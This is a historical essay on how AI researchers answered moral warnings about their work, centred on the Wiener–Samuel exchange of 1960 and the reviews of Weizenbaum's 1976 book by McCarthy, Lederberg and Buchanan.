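# How AI researchers responded to moral warnings, from Weizenbaum in 1976 to the signed statements of 2023 to 2026

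## The people who warned, and what counts as a response

Since the 1970s, several respected people have told those who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) systems for a living that some of their work was wrong or dangerous. These practitioners have responded with ridicule, silence, long rebuttals and new research programmes, and have occasionally changed a decision.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not let computers make certain decisions, however capable the computers became. More broadly, he criticized instrumental reason, the habit of working out the best means to an end without judging the end. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", his word for choosing not to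 pursue certain kinds of knowledge or technology. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that the progress of AI terrified him, and he expressed this fear publicly, and with more urgency, in 2023. From that year on, researchers and executives signed a series of open letters and short statements. Some of these concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

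Writers often treat the people who gave these warnings as outsiders, which describes some of them better than others. A respected outsider here means someone with high standing in computing or science who speaks from outside mainstream AI research or has broken with it. Joy fits easily, since he made his name in operating systems and never worked in AI. Hofstadter had spent decades writing AI programs, but they were small, unfashionable ones that made analogies between strings of letters. The signatories of 2023 included people who were clearly not outsiders, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did as much as anyone to create modern neural networks, and the heads of several leading laboratories.

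Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed remarks back on them. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he wanted the simplest possible program, with psychological prompts scripted beforehand, to see whether people would credit it with intelligence. That moved the argument from what machines can do to how easily they mislead people. But his doubts were older than ELIZA. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) describes his first paper, which took up little more than two pages of the trade magazine *Datamation* in 1962, when he worked for General Electric. The paper described a simple strategy for the board game gomoku, and Weizenbaum was interested in the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" that the program gave. He spent the first half page mocking the field's ideas of intelligence. He was therefore a critic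 of the field long before 1976, but in 1962 he was complaining about inflated claims and had not yet said that any of the work was morally wrong.

Whether Weizenbaum still belonged to the field after 1976 depended partly on how his colleagues treated him. Sociologists use the term boundary-work for how members of a field decide who and what counts as part of it. Being a critic may also put some distance between a person and the field. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, remarked in 1962 that specialists do the science, so broad criticism of it must come from people who know less than they do.

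### Warnings, criticisms and forecasts

A moral warning is a claim that practitioners should not do some AI work, or should do it differently, because of what it may do to people. A feasibility criticism is a claim that AI cannot do what its builders promise. A forecast is a claim about what machines will do, and usually by when. People often confuse the three, and a researcher who has refuted one may believe they have refuted the others too.

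Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, reported an example of each. The forecast came from Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important new mathematical theorem. In 1964, with three years left, Simon stood by it. (A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997.) The prediction included no view on whether anyone should build such a machine.

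The psychologist Ulric Neisser made the feasibility criticism. He argued that human thought grows with the whole organism, depends on feelings and serves many motives at once, and that existing and proposed programs had none of these features. He doubted that anyone would soon find a way to add them.

Burck took the moral warning from an article in *Science* about the misuse of computers, by David Johnson, who worked at the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler. They feared that a machine's neat, unhesitating answers would tempt people to skip their own judgments of value. A highway department might let a computer choose a route from physical measurements and forget that the road could be ugly. Officers who nominally made the decisions in military systems might have no time to make them. Johnson and Kobler called the development of AI inevitable and asked for caution.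 Their article still counts as a moral warning because they wanted people to do the work differently.

A moral warning can also rest on a claim about what machines cannot do. Neisser wrote that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He saw the danger in giving a shallow machine a decision that needed depth, so better machines would weaken his warning. Weizenbaum's warning does not depend on such limits. As the historian Zachary Loeb reads him, Weizenbaum asked whether computers should do certain things and considered "could they?" the wrong question.

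### Dismissed, absorbed, acted on

The term "response" also needs a definition. Suppose a university laboratory is writing a program to decide which patients get a hospital's last intensive-care beds, and a well-known statistician writes in a published article that no program should make that decision.

The researchers have *dismissed* the warning if they carry on as before, whether they reply that she has never built a medical system or do not reply at all. They have *absorbed* it if they make it a topic of research, teaching or official statements while the main work goes on. For example, they might invite her to lecture, hire someone to study fairness in allocating beds, and publish a page of principles, but still finish the program on the original schedule. They have *acted on* it if they would otherwise have gone ahead, but instead drop the program, hold it back until doctors can overrule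 it, or limit it to giving advice.

That last condition is the hard one to establish. If the laboratory had cancelled the program because it had run out of money, the cancellation would look the same to an observer but would not count. The labels are not judgments of anyone's conduct. The statistician may be mistaken, in which case the researchers are right to dismiss her. The labels can also change over time. The person hired to study fairness may produce the method that later leads the laboratory to hold the program back.

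Johnson and Kobler met with some of both lesser responses, dismissal and absorption. Burck reported that some computer people dismissed the pair, complaining that they took computer owners to be "vastly stupid" or bent on self-destruction. He also reported absorption, since military and computer experts were already studying the problems raised by the machines' speed. He mentioned no project that anyone had stopped. He even took the existence of warnings as evidence that people would heed them. That does not follow, because people who notice a danger and publish a warning may have no power over the work.

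### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The clearest precedent for the later exchanges took place in *Science*. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a 1950 passage reprinted in *The history of digital ethics* (2025), he feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. In December 1959 he lectured on automation at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* published an adapted version on 6 May 1960.

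Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by rejecting the common reassurance that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move using fixed weights for factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program stops from time to time, reviews its past games, works out which weights would have best matched the games won, and continues with those. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

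Wiener drew two dangers from this. The first was that machines could act too fast for people to intervene. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but by then it might have finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however well he understands cars. The second danger was a badly stated purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell. A machine that learned war from a war game could win on points at the cost of the country, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. He wrote that people who could not interfere with a machine in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

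Wiener called this a moral problem and compared it to slavery, where a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot fully have both. He asked scientists to think hard about where the full use of their new powers would lead, but he did not ask anyone to stop. He also denied that faster was always better. He avoided making forecasts. Friends of his expected master-level chess programs in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to give a date.

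Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. Its apparent intentions, he said, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed believed either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. The phrase "Wiener to the contrary", which names his target, is missing from that version but appears in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*.

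The two men agreed that the program beat its programmer. Samuel thought the programmer had control because he had written the rules. Wiener thought control also required understanding the results soon enough to intervene, and both claims can be true of the same machine. Samuel answered as if the danger came from a machine's will, so his argument does bear on the comparison with slavery, where the machine seems to have purposes of its own. It does not answer the bottle factory example, where the machine needs no will to do harm because, like Wiener's genies, it carries out its instruction literally.

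Samuel held to his view, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he described the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Burck that people would necessarily stay on top, because a machine could do nothing new until someone had shown it how, and showing it would take still greater human understanding. The claim about understanding has not held up well, because engineers now train neural networks whose inner workings they cannot fully explain, so machines have gained abilities without a matching gain in human understanding.

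Other technical people conceded more of the danger but attributed it to the people who used computers. The computer scientist Robert Fano compared the computer to a knife, harmful in irresponsible hands, and pointed out that nobody would ban knives. He was quoted in a magazine feature that accompanied *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener.

By the definitions above, Samuel dismissed Wiener's warning, although he gave reasons. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, describes the warning as still "largely disregarded", except that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had recently returned to it. Russell, himself an insider who warns, objected in *Scientific American* that some AI researchers had dismissed out of hand the problem of ensuring the safety of superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability at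 nearly all mental tasks.

### The record and its gaps

Historians of these exchanges work from book reviews, letters, memoirs, interviews, surveys and institutional records. Memoirs and late interviews are the most readable of these sources but need the most care, as Samuel's case shows. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an older paper of Wiener's as level-headed, but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel had answered Wiener with an argument in 1960, but a historian with only the 1981 document would conclude that he had never engaged with Wiener at all.

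Reviews and published replies are dated, but they come from people who cared enough to write. A researcher who read a warning and ignored it left no record, and neither did one who was troubled by it and quietly chose another project. In the archive, both look the same as a researcher who never heard of the warning. The written record therefore misses some indifference and some influence, and nobody can say which it misses more. Surveys reach some of these researchers, but the results depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. Institutional records show what an organisation decided and when, but the people who draft them often have the public in mind and seldom include every motive.

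Loeb uses Weizenbaum's correspondence with Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic of technology, to place Weizenbaum in a community of critics. This corrects the frequent portrayal of him as a lone prophet, though Loeb also finds that he felt lonely in that role.

Another difficulty is that insiders, and writers close to them, wrote much of the standard history of AI, including Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993) and Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010). Scholars sympathetic to the critics object that such books tell a story of progress interrupted by two opponents, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both Berkeley philosophers who argued chiefly about what computers could do or understand. That story leaves out Mortimer Taube, a former director of research divisions at the Library of Congress, who in 1961 attacked AI for its cost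 and social irresponsibility as well as its philosophy. It also barely mentions the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. According to *The history of digital ethics*, he asked in 1968 how people could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers" in a computerised world, and demanded a Hippocratic oath for scientists.

The choice of names makes the objection plausible. If it is right, readers of the standard histories will overrate philosophers' criticism of AI's feasibility and underrate moral warnings from technical people. The objectors have a stake of their own, and so do popular writers. Pessimists Archive, a project about past panics over technology, uses the quarrel of 1960 as an example of failed prophecies, while the paper on AI in education treats Wiener's article as wisdom that people ignored. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint of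 the Pessimists Archive essay, reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over. That page is better evidence of how the industry answered Wiener than either interpretation.

People who study the warnings still disagree about whether practitioners' responses depended on who gave the warning. They also disagree about whether the researchers who changed their minds did so because of arguments or because new machines surprised them, and whether the warnings changed what laboratories built and released or only what laboratories said.

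## Weizenbaum's 1976 book and the replies of AI researchers

Weizenbaum traced *Computer Power and Human Reason* to the way people had reacted to ELIZA, the conversation program he wrote between 1964 and 1966. It consisted of a language analyser and a script, a set of rules for playing one role. Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that a keyword in the typed sentence triggered a "decomposition" rule, which split the sentence into pieces, and a "reassembly" rule then built a reply. When a young woman typed that she needed some help, the program put a stock phrase in front of the words "some help" to produce a question about what it would mean to her if she got some help. When she mentioned her mother, it produced a request to hear more about her family, though it had no information about help, mothers or the woman.

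Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a Rogerian psychotherapist because such a therapist's main technique, reflecting patients' statements back to them, is easy to imitate. He could instead have written a script about cooking eggs or managing a bank account. He called the therapist version a parody. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, he wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret conversations with a machine, but the program's fame obscured that purpose.

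Weizenbaum described three shocks from his program ELIZA in the book's introduction, which the magazine Computers and People reprinted in 1976. Some practising psychiatrists thought the program could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy. Other people believed it had solved the general problem of computer language understanding, although he had tried to explain that no general solution was possible. He was also shocked by how users reacted. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested examining everyone's overnight conversations, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

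According to The Guardian's *‘A certain danger lurks there’* (2023), Weizenbaum was not alarmed by one such story at first, and took it as evidence that ELIZA was good at keeping up the "illusion of understanding". He later wrote that the psychiatrists' plans had been his awakening. The reactions also gave him a political worry, that if even educated people credited a small program with understanding, the public would make decisions about new technology based on what it imagined the technology to be.

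### The argument of the book

Weizenbaum complained that even Hubert Dreyfus kept to the technical question of what computers can and cannot do. He began his own argument by conceding that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. He also thought it wrong to call something impossible merely because nobody yet knew how to do it.

Weizenbaum next argued that people acquire much of their knowledge by growing up among other people, which he called socialization. Someone learns what grief is, or what a hand on the shoulder means, partly by having a body, a childhood and a family. A computer would have to acquire its knowledge in some other way, so however intelligent it became, its intelligence would remain alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs. He chose the word "alien" rather than "inferior". A machine could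 surpass every human being at chess or chemistry and still not understand bereavement.

From this he concluded that people ought not to give computers certain tasks. The conclusion needs a moral premise as well, because the fact that a machine is a stranger to something does not by itself make it wrong to use the machine. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to supply the whole chain. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reconstructed it, the book has three propositions:

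- It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons".
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
- Therefore it is wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan found the first proposition hard to apply. In an election, for instance, everyone wants officials to treat voters as anonymous. The example seriously weakens the premise as Weizenbaum worded it, since he held that any treatment of someone as less than a whole person dehumanizes them. It weakens the conclusion less, because the conclusion covers only tasks that call for empathy, and counting votes does not.

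Buchanan's reconstruction leaves out Weizenbaum's claim, made in the preface, that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they could. Weizenbaum added in the introduction that the question of computers' proper place would remain urgent even if they could imitate people in every respect. The argument from alien intelligence cannot support this position, since a perfect imitation would not be alien, so he needed another reason, which his examples provide.

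Weizenbaum's argument rested on his attack on instrumental reason. The University of St Andrews' lecture slides on the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarise one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel able to oppose it on moral grounds alone, so they proposed the widespread use of land mines instead. They had found a better means to an end they never questioned. Weizenbaum thought that this habit predated computers but that computers had strengthened it, because people who think of everything as computation come to treat every human conflict as a technical problem.

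### Machine psychotherapy and speech recognition

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues had suggested that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour in hospitals that were short of therapists. Human therapists would help design and operate it. In January 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of terminals like large telephone booths, where people could talk to a computer psychotherapist for a few dollars a session.

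Weizenbaum objected that a therapist has to take part in the patient's experience and come to understand it through empathy. That objection depends on what machines lack, so it would weaken if a program acquired the missing experience. He also objected to what the treatment would do to the patient, which he compared with what surgery does to surgeons. Surgeons need psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but he thought that many of them, after years of practice, came to see everyone as an object, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to the same view of themselves. This second objection would still apply if the machines improved, because therapy from even a very capable program might lead patients to think of people as things that a program can repair.

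Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce tools that amounted to "an attack on life itself" or that replaced "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", such as machine psychotherapy. He also wanted them to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", among which he included speech recognition. The Defense Department was paying for the research, and he believed it saw the project as a long step towards an automated battlefield. He also expected governments and other large organisations to use the technology for snooping.

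Weizenbaum worried about who would own a program that transcribes telephone calls. The argument about alien intelligence doesn't apply to such a program, because transcription needs no empathy. Lederberg, the Stanford geneticist whose review is discussed below, agreed that the program might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but pointed out that it might also relieve millions of office workers of the mindless task of transcribing other people's words. Both men were right. Ordinary office software now transcribes meetings, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe National Security Agency (NSA) systems that turn calls into searchable text.

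### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's answer

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed Stanford's AI laboratory, answered with a review called "An Unreasonable Book". He had a personal reason to be angry. He had once asked what judges know that nobody can tell a computer, and Weizenbaum had called it obscene even to ask. McCarthy sent his review to colleagues over the computer network that linked research laboratories and gathered their comments in a shared directory. Weizenbaum replied over the same network on 16 April 1976.

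Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, first addressed two charges about motive. McCarthy had repeatedly attributed the book's positions to "new left" ideology, and had warned outside observers that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum replied that "new left" was being used as "pinko" and "commie" had been in earlier years, and he called the story about MIT "bizarre and absurd". Neither charge bears on whether a computer should treat patients. McCarthy did have some grounds for seeing politics in the book, however. Weizenbaum put quotation marks around "Defense" in the department's name and justified them in his reply. He also said he shared the concern of critics of technological society including Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul.

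McCarthy then listed what he took to be the book's five main points, the first being that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum replied by quoting his own sentence about seeing no bound on machine intelligence, and on this point he was plainly right. McCarthy had treated a moral warning as a claim about what is feasible. He was not the only one to read the book this way, though. Lederberg also thought it set a permanent limit on machines, and Weizenbaum had flatly remarked in the introduction that computers cannot imitate man in every respect. The historian Philipp Sarasin, who reread the book nearly half a century later, also found its argument sweeping and contradictory (Sarasin 2022). Weizenbaum had just complained, with reason, about a reviewer who guessed at motives, but he weakened his correction by adding that the mistake showed McCarthy's preoccupation with power.

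The second point was that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. Weizenbaum accepted this as a fair statement of his view. McCarthy remarked that if nobody should do a task, computers should not do it either. This is true but leaves out disputed cases such as psychotherapy, which both men thought somebody should sometimes practise. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine doing it if it cured people. Weizenbaum asked what would be sacrificed for the cure, since prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders.

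Weizenbaum's comparison with lobotomy shows that removing a symptom is not enough to justify a treatment. It does not show that machine therapy resembles lobotomy, and he offered no evidence that it did. He wrote that he believed the practice would spread an image of human beings that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". Researchers could in principle test this claim about consequences by comparing how patients treated by programs and patients treated by people come to regard themselves. McCarthy, who wanted to argue in terms of costs and benefits, could have accepted the result.

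The third point, that science had led people to a wrong view of life, was closer to the text than Weizenbaum admitted. He replied that no view of life is simply correct or wrong, and that science impoverishes people's view only when they treat it as the sole legitimate perspective. But he had written in the book's introduction that science had become a "slow-acting poison". He explained a page later that he meant the habit of attributing certainty to science, which had discredited every other way of understanding. McCarthy took up the phrase but left out this explanation, and Weizenbaum did not mention the phrase in his reply.

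Weizenbaum and McCarthy really did disagree on the fourth point, that science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge. Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew that his children were biologically his, and whether the ancients had had any reliable knowledge. Paternity was an odd example, because a laboratory test can correct a family's beliefs about it. But it does show that people act on many beliefs that no scientist has checked. McCarthy could have replied that everyday knowledge also rests on evidence, and differs from science mainly in how carefully people collect the evidence.

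The last point on McCarthy's list was that certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum said he knew of very few bad people and gave Hitler and Himmler as examples. He thought some of the colleagues he had criticized were often wrong and sometimes irresponsible when they addressed the public. But he called the Defense Department bad on the whole.

Some smaller disputes are easier to settle. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of arguing that researchers should give up if nobody had solved the problem of AI in twenty years, but the passage Weizenbaum cited in reply argues the opposite. McCarthy also objected to what he read as a claim that the Defense Department funded speech recognition in order to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum had instead predicted how large organisations would use the technology. To support the prediction, he cited an August 1975 newspaper report that the NSA was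 intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone traffic and sorting it by computer. He believed that telephone calls were excluded for purely technical reasons.

Weizenbaum misread McCarthy in turn. He had written that people who are sure of their own identity don't need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought such a maxim needs a priesthood to apply it to particular cases. This puzzled Weizenbaum, who had meant that nobody needs experts on moral questions. But McCarthy was worried about cases where two people are both sure of who they are and disagree about an experiment. Someone then has to decide, and the maxim doesn't help that person do so. McCarthy had also asserted that moral philosophy had never produced a plausible model of how human beliefs relate to the physical world. Weizenbaum mocked this as "God-like humility" but didn't name such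 a model, which would have answered it. He ended by observing that it was no wonder they talked past one another.

McCarthy reviewed the book again, more briefly, for *Physics Today* in January 1977. This time he acknowledged that Weizenbaum set no limit on what computers could do except where a task required understanding people, a reading much closer to the book than his first. He still thought it a mistake to settle such matters by calling things obscene. He argued that the public should weigh an application's advantages and disadvantages once it became concrete, and asked readers to imagine the 1976 presidential candidates debating computer psychiatry when no program could practise it. But by the time the public debates a working system, it already has an owner, and the Defense Department was already paying for speech recognition when McCarthy wrote.

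McCarthy's criticism was stronger on the freedom to do research. Weizenbaum objected to some hypotheses as well as to some applications, including Herbert Simon's theory that a human being is a fairly simple organism whose behaviour looks complex because its environment is complex. Weizenbaum accepted that scientists could keep an open mind about such ideas but thought it could be immoral to adopt them, even tentatively. McCarthy compared this with the religious pressure on science in Darwin's day. Scientists often adopt a hypothesis tentatively to find out whether it is false, and even a good argument against putting computers in charge of patients is not a reason to stop doing so.

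### Lederberg's concession

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, wrote *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* for *The New York Times Book Review*, which accepted it but, as far as he knew, never printed it. He took the book to predict that machines would never emulate human creative imagination to any significant degree. He thought this prediction could not be criticized scientifically until someone made tangible advances, and he called Weizenbaum's arguments for it "mainly repetitious assertions of his personal faith".

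The description fits that prediction well enough, but the moral argument depends instead on the premise about experience, which Lederberg accepted in his next paragraph. He wrote that the knowledge behind compassion and judgment requires a lifetime of having been human, or "in a word, of having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would be offered this, and so expected many realms to remain uniquely human. He added that people should hold the human beings they trust for moral leadership to the same standard. Anyone who accepts this much has accepted most of Weizenbaum's case about psychotherapy.

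Lederberg also agreed that people must not hand over moral responsibility, but he revised how he put it. In *Weizenbaum book* (Lederberg, 1976), the version he sent to McCarthy on 19 March 1976, he wrote that those who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that may follow. In the later text he warned that giving up responsibility for moral decisions, whether to machines or to "super-human abstractions", could ignite the holocaust again. In *Weizenbaum book reviews* (Lederberg, 1976), he told Buchanan that he had changed only this sentence, after Weizenbaum pointed out a meaning he had not intended, though the later text also has a new paragraph on psychotherapy.

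He conceded nothing on the study of the mind. He accused Weizenbaum of obscurantism for suggesting that the human brain is fundamentally incomprehensible. Biologists, he recalled, had once held the same view about the chemistry of reproduction. He thought this belief was a major reason it took so long to understand DNA, which then proved remarkably simple. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who declares a question unanswerable, but it does little to settle whether a hospital should use the answer in a particular way.

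Weizenbaum, whose family had fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy, feared that a successful imitation of human intelligence would encourage people to treat one another as mere machines. Lederberg thought this history was confused, because the most savage tyrannies he knew of, including Nazism, had been certain that living things possess a unique vital force and had believed that one people had more than its share. He thought scientists who study the mechanisms of life were too impressed by their complexity to join holy wars. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that a mechanistic philosophy leads to massacre, but it does not address Weizenbaum's fear about patients, which concerned a slower and more ordinary harm.

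In his added paragraph on psychotherapy, Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users had really been confused, or whether many found the dialogue useful while knowing they were at best talking to themselves. He compared the program to a book, since patients do most of the work of gaining insight. He was sceptical of computer therapy but thought that only evidence of its benefits and costs could settle the matter.

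Weizenbaum's own anecdotes support Lederberg. The secretary knew that she was typing to a program. Her wish for privacy shows that she had typed something private, and people also object when someone reads their diary, without believing that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum was too quick to take the accusations of spying as clear evidence that people were treating the computer as a person. But people who know what a program is can still be moved by it. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, a rereading of the book, quotes an OpenAI employee who felt "heard & warm" after an emotional conversation with ChatGPT. She had never tried therapy and supposed that it was probably like this. If she was mistaken, it was about therapy rather than the machine, which is closer to what Weizenbaum feared than the delusion he described.

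### Which work should researchers refuse?

Buchanan thought the book deserved discussion, and he made the objection that has held up best. Weizenbaum told researchers to renounce work with unforeseeable side effects or with obvious potential for gross misuse. Buchanan pointed out that almost any research on energy, communication or transport interesting enough to be used in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects or could be used in an attack on life. The rule would therefore forbid nearly everything, so it could not help a laboratory choose what to work on. Lederberg made a similar point with a list of innovators from Prometheus and Gutenberg to Oppenheimer. People still argued about whether their innovations had been dangerous, and he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in identifying the dangerous ones in advance.

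The rule would be hard to follow, as ELIZA shows. Weizenbaum wrote the program as a modest experiment with language, and the rule would not have helped him foresee in 1964 that he would persuade psychiatrists to automate their profession.

Weizenbaum had partly anticipated the complaint. He presented the criteria as his own and subjective, and said he was asking others only for the courage to refuse when an inner voice told them that an act was wrong. Buchanan replied that nobody knows what another person's conscience says, so learning that a colleague has consulted it makes nobody much safer. This objection is decisive for a funding agency or a government. It matters less to a programmer deciding whether to join a project, who can refuse without having a rule for everyone else. Weizenbaum moved between defending personal refusal and proposing a general rule. When he wrote that computers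 *ought not* to do certain things, he was claiming more than that he would decline to help, and he should have given his readers a test for that claim.

Weizenbaum's rule about empathy comes closer to being a workable test. Most people could use it to separate tasks like therapy from tasks like payroll, and would disagree only about tasks in between, such as teaching or nursing.

A passage on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms, alarmed both Buchanan and McCarthy. Some biologists had proposed a moratorium on certain experiments and given their reasons. Weizenbaum asked why they felt any need to give reasons, when the duty to stop treating life as an object should be enough. Buchanan called this anti-rationalism. He asked how the public and its representatives could make informed decisions if scientists did not explain why they wanted to stop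 or continue. Buchanan's objection is sound, and Weizenbaum's own conduct supports it. In his answer to McCarthy, Weizenbaum gave reasons for opposing machine psychotherapy, and those pages are more persuasive than his appeals to disgust.

Buchanan preferred Norbert Wiener, who advised people in *God & Golem, Inc.* to "render unto man the things which are man's" and to leave to the computer the things that belong to it. But this advice has the same gap that Buchanan found in Weizenbaum, because it does not specify which things belong to whom.

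Buchanan developed the idea further than Wiener had. Weizenbaum had complained that programs were becoming too complex for anyone to understand, and that managers and physicians were ceasing to feel responsible for the programs' decisions. Buchanan turned this complaint into a standard of competence, under which a good manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains willing to override them. He then asked how researchers could write programs that display their line of reasoning, answer questions about their assumptions and make their limits plain. This is the most useful form of absorption. It turns a reason for refusing some work into a list of interesting problems, but it leaves out the possibility that a program should not do a job even if it could explain itself perfectly.

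### Old forecasts and personal attacks

Weizenbaum quoted his colleagues' early predictions at length. Lederberg complained that Weizenbaum had bludgeoned them with selected quotations from twenty years before, and Buchanan suggested that the claims about AI seemed to disturb Weizenbaum more than the work did. Both reviewers agreed that the predictions were bad. Lederberg wrote that forecasts of machine translation and master-level chess "within the visible future" had been simply wrong. Buchanan thought the forecasters should have promised to simulate some aspects of human thought and to complement human problem solvers.

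The old quotations were unfair as evidence about AI research in 1976, because many people in the field had become more careful. Quoting them made more sense as part of an argument about the public, which had heard the promises but seldom the corrections. Some of Weizenbaum's evidence was recent. Sagan wrote about the telephone booths in 1975, and the speech recognition project was under way.

Benjamin Kuipers, then a graduate student at MIT, thought the book's harsh accusations against AI researchers obscured the important concerns it raised and distracted readers from its more valuable abstract points. Buchanan complained of "backbiting". Weizenbaum's writing on what he called the compulsive programmer, the subject of an article and a chapter of the book, shows the kind of criticism they objected to. In the article, he described a pathology involving fantasies of omnipotence and likened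 the programmer's defences to those of people who believe in magic (Weizenbaum, 1975). A reader who recognised himself or his students in this description was unlikely to be receptive to what else Weizenbaum had to say. But the complaints about tone have no bearing on whether his case about psychotherapy was sound.

People outside the field could be much warmer about the book. The physicist Daniel Greenberger thought it profound and protested that *Physics Today* had asked McCarthy to review it, although it criticized his work. In *Book-review complaint*, Greenberger (1977) wanted a knowledgeable reviewer with no stake in the quarrel, and space for both sides to reply. His complaint was reasonable, but McCarthy's having a stake does not make his arguments weaker. By the same standard, Lederberg and Buchanan had a stake too, because they had helped create DENDRAL, a program that worked out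 the structure of chemical compounds and one of the few AI projects Weizenbaum praised.

In September 1976 Buchanan was preparing a Stanford memo reprinting his, McCarthy's and Lederberg's reviews, and he invited Weizenbaum to comment on all three. Weizenbaum (1976) replied that his answer to McCarthy could stand, since McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify (or "correct") his review. He did not find Buchanan's review offensive, so he did not feel driven by anger to respond. He thought it was deep enough to deserve a careful reply, but said he would not find the time to write one.

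## What followed from Weizenbaum's warning after 1976

In letters to Lewis Mumford, which Loeb has studied, Weizenbaum reported how his colleagues were taking the book. Mumford's replies have not survived. Mumford had read the whole manuscript and convinced Weizenbaum that a scientist should repeat what humanists had been saying for years. In 1973 Weizenbaum wrote that the task frightened him as surgery would frighten a layman. He dreaded his colleagues' reactions more than his students'.

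In November 1974 Weizenbaum told Mumford that graduate students in AI had read the manuscript and had "not rejected its message out of hand". He said they agreed that its subjects should at least be on the agenda. This was modest support, because agreeing to discuss a question doesn't commit anyone to an answer, and students have reasons to be polite to a professor.

By March 1976, many colleagues had thanked Weizenbaum for the book. They told him they shared many of his concerns but had never said so publicly. He thought the book had reassured them that they were allowed to hold unconventional ideas, and their silence saddened him. He did not name them, so nobody can check how many there were or how much of the book they agreed with. Someone who worried about wiretapping might have seen nothing wrong with a computer psychotherapist. But if even some of them meant what they said, the published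 reviews make the field look more united against him than it was.

Jobs and military grants may explain part of the silence. Another reason was the risk of public attack, which Weizenbaum saw in April 1976 at a conference at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology. The historian Melvin Kranzberg denounced the "enemies of technology" there and singled out Mumford, and people who watched could see what they risked by agreeing with Mumford aloud. Weizenbaum defended Mumford, who was his friend. He complained afterwards that Kranzberg had used a "very neat trick", crediting technology with all the good it did and blaming human weakness for all the harm. Robert Fano had argued in the same way when he compared the computer to a knife.

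In 1979 Michael Dertouzos, who directed the MIT laboratory where Weizenbaum worked, and Joel Moses edited a collection called *The Computer Age*. They printed an essay by Weizenbaum followed by two replies that disagreed with him. No other chapter had replies, including the optimistic ones. Loeb suspects that the editors included the essay so that others could attack it, but they may have thought it the chapter most worth arguing with.

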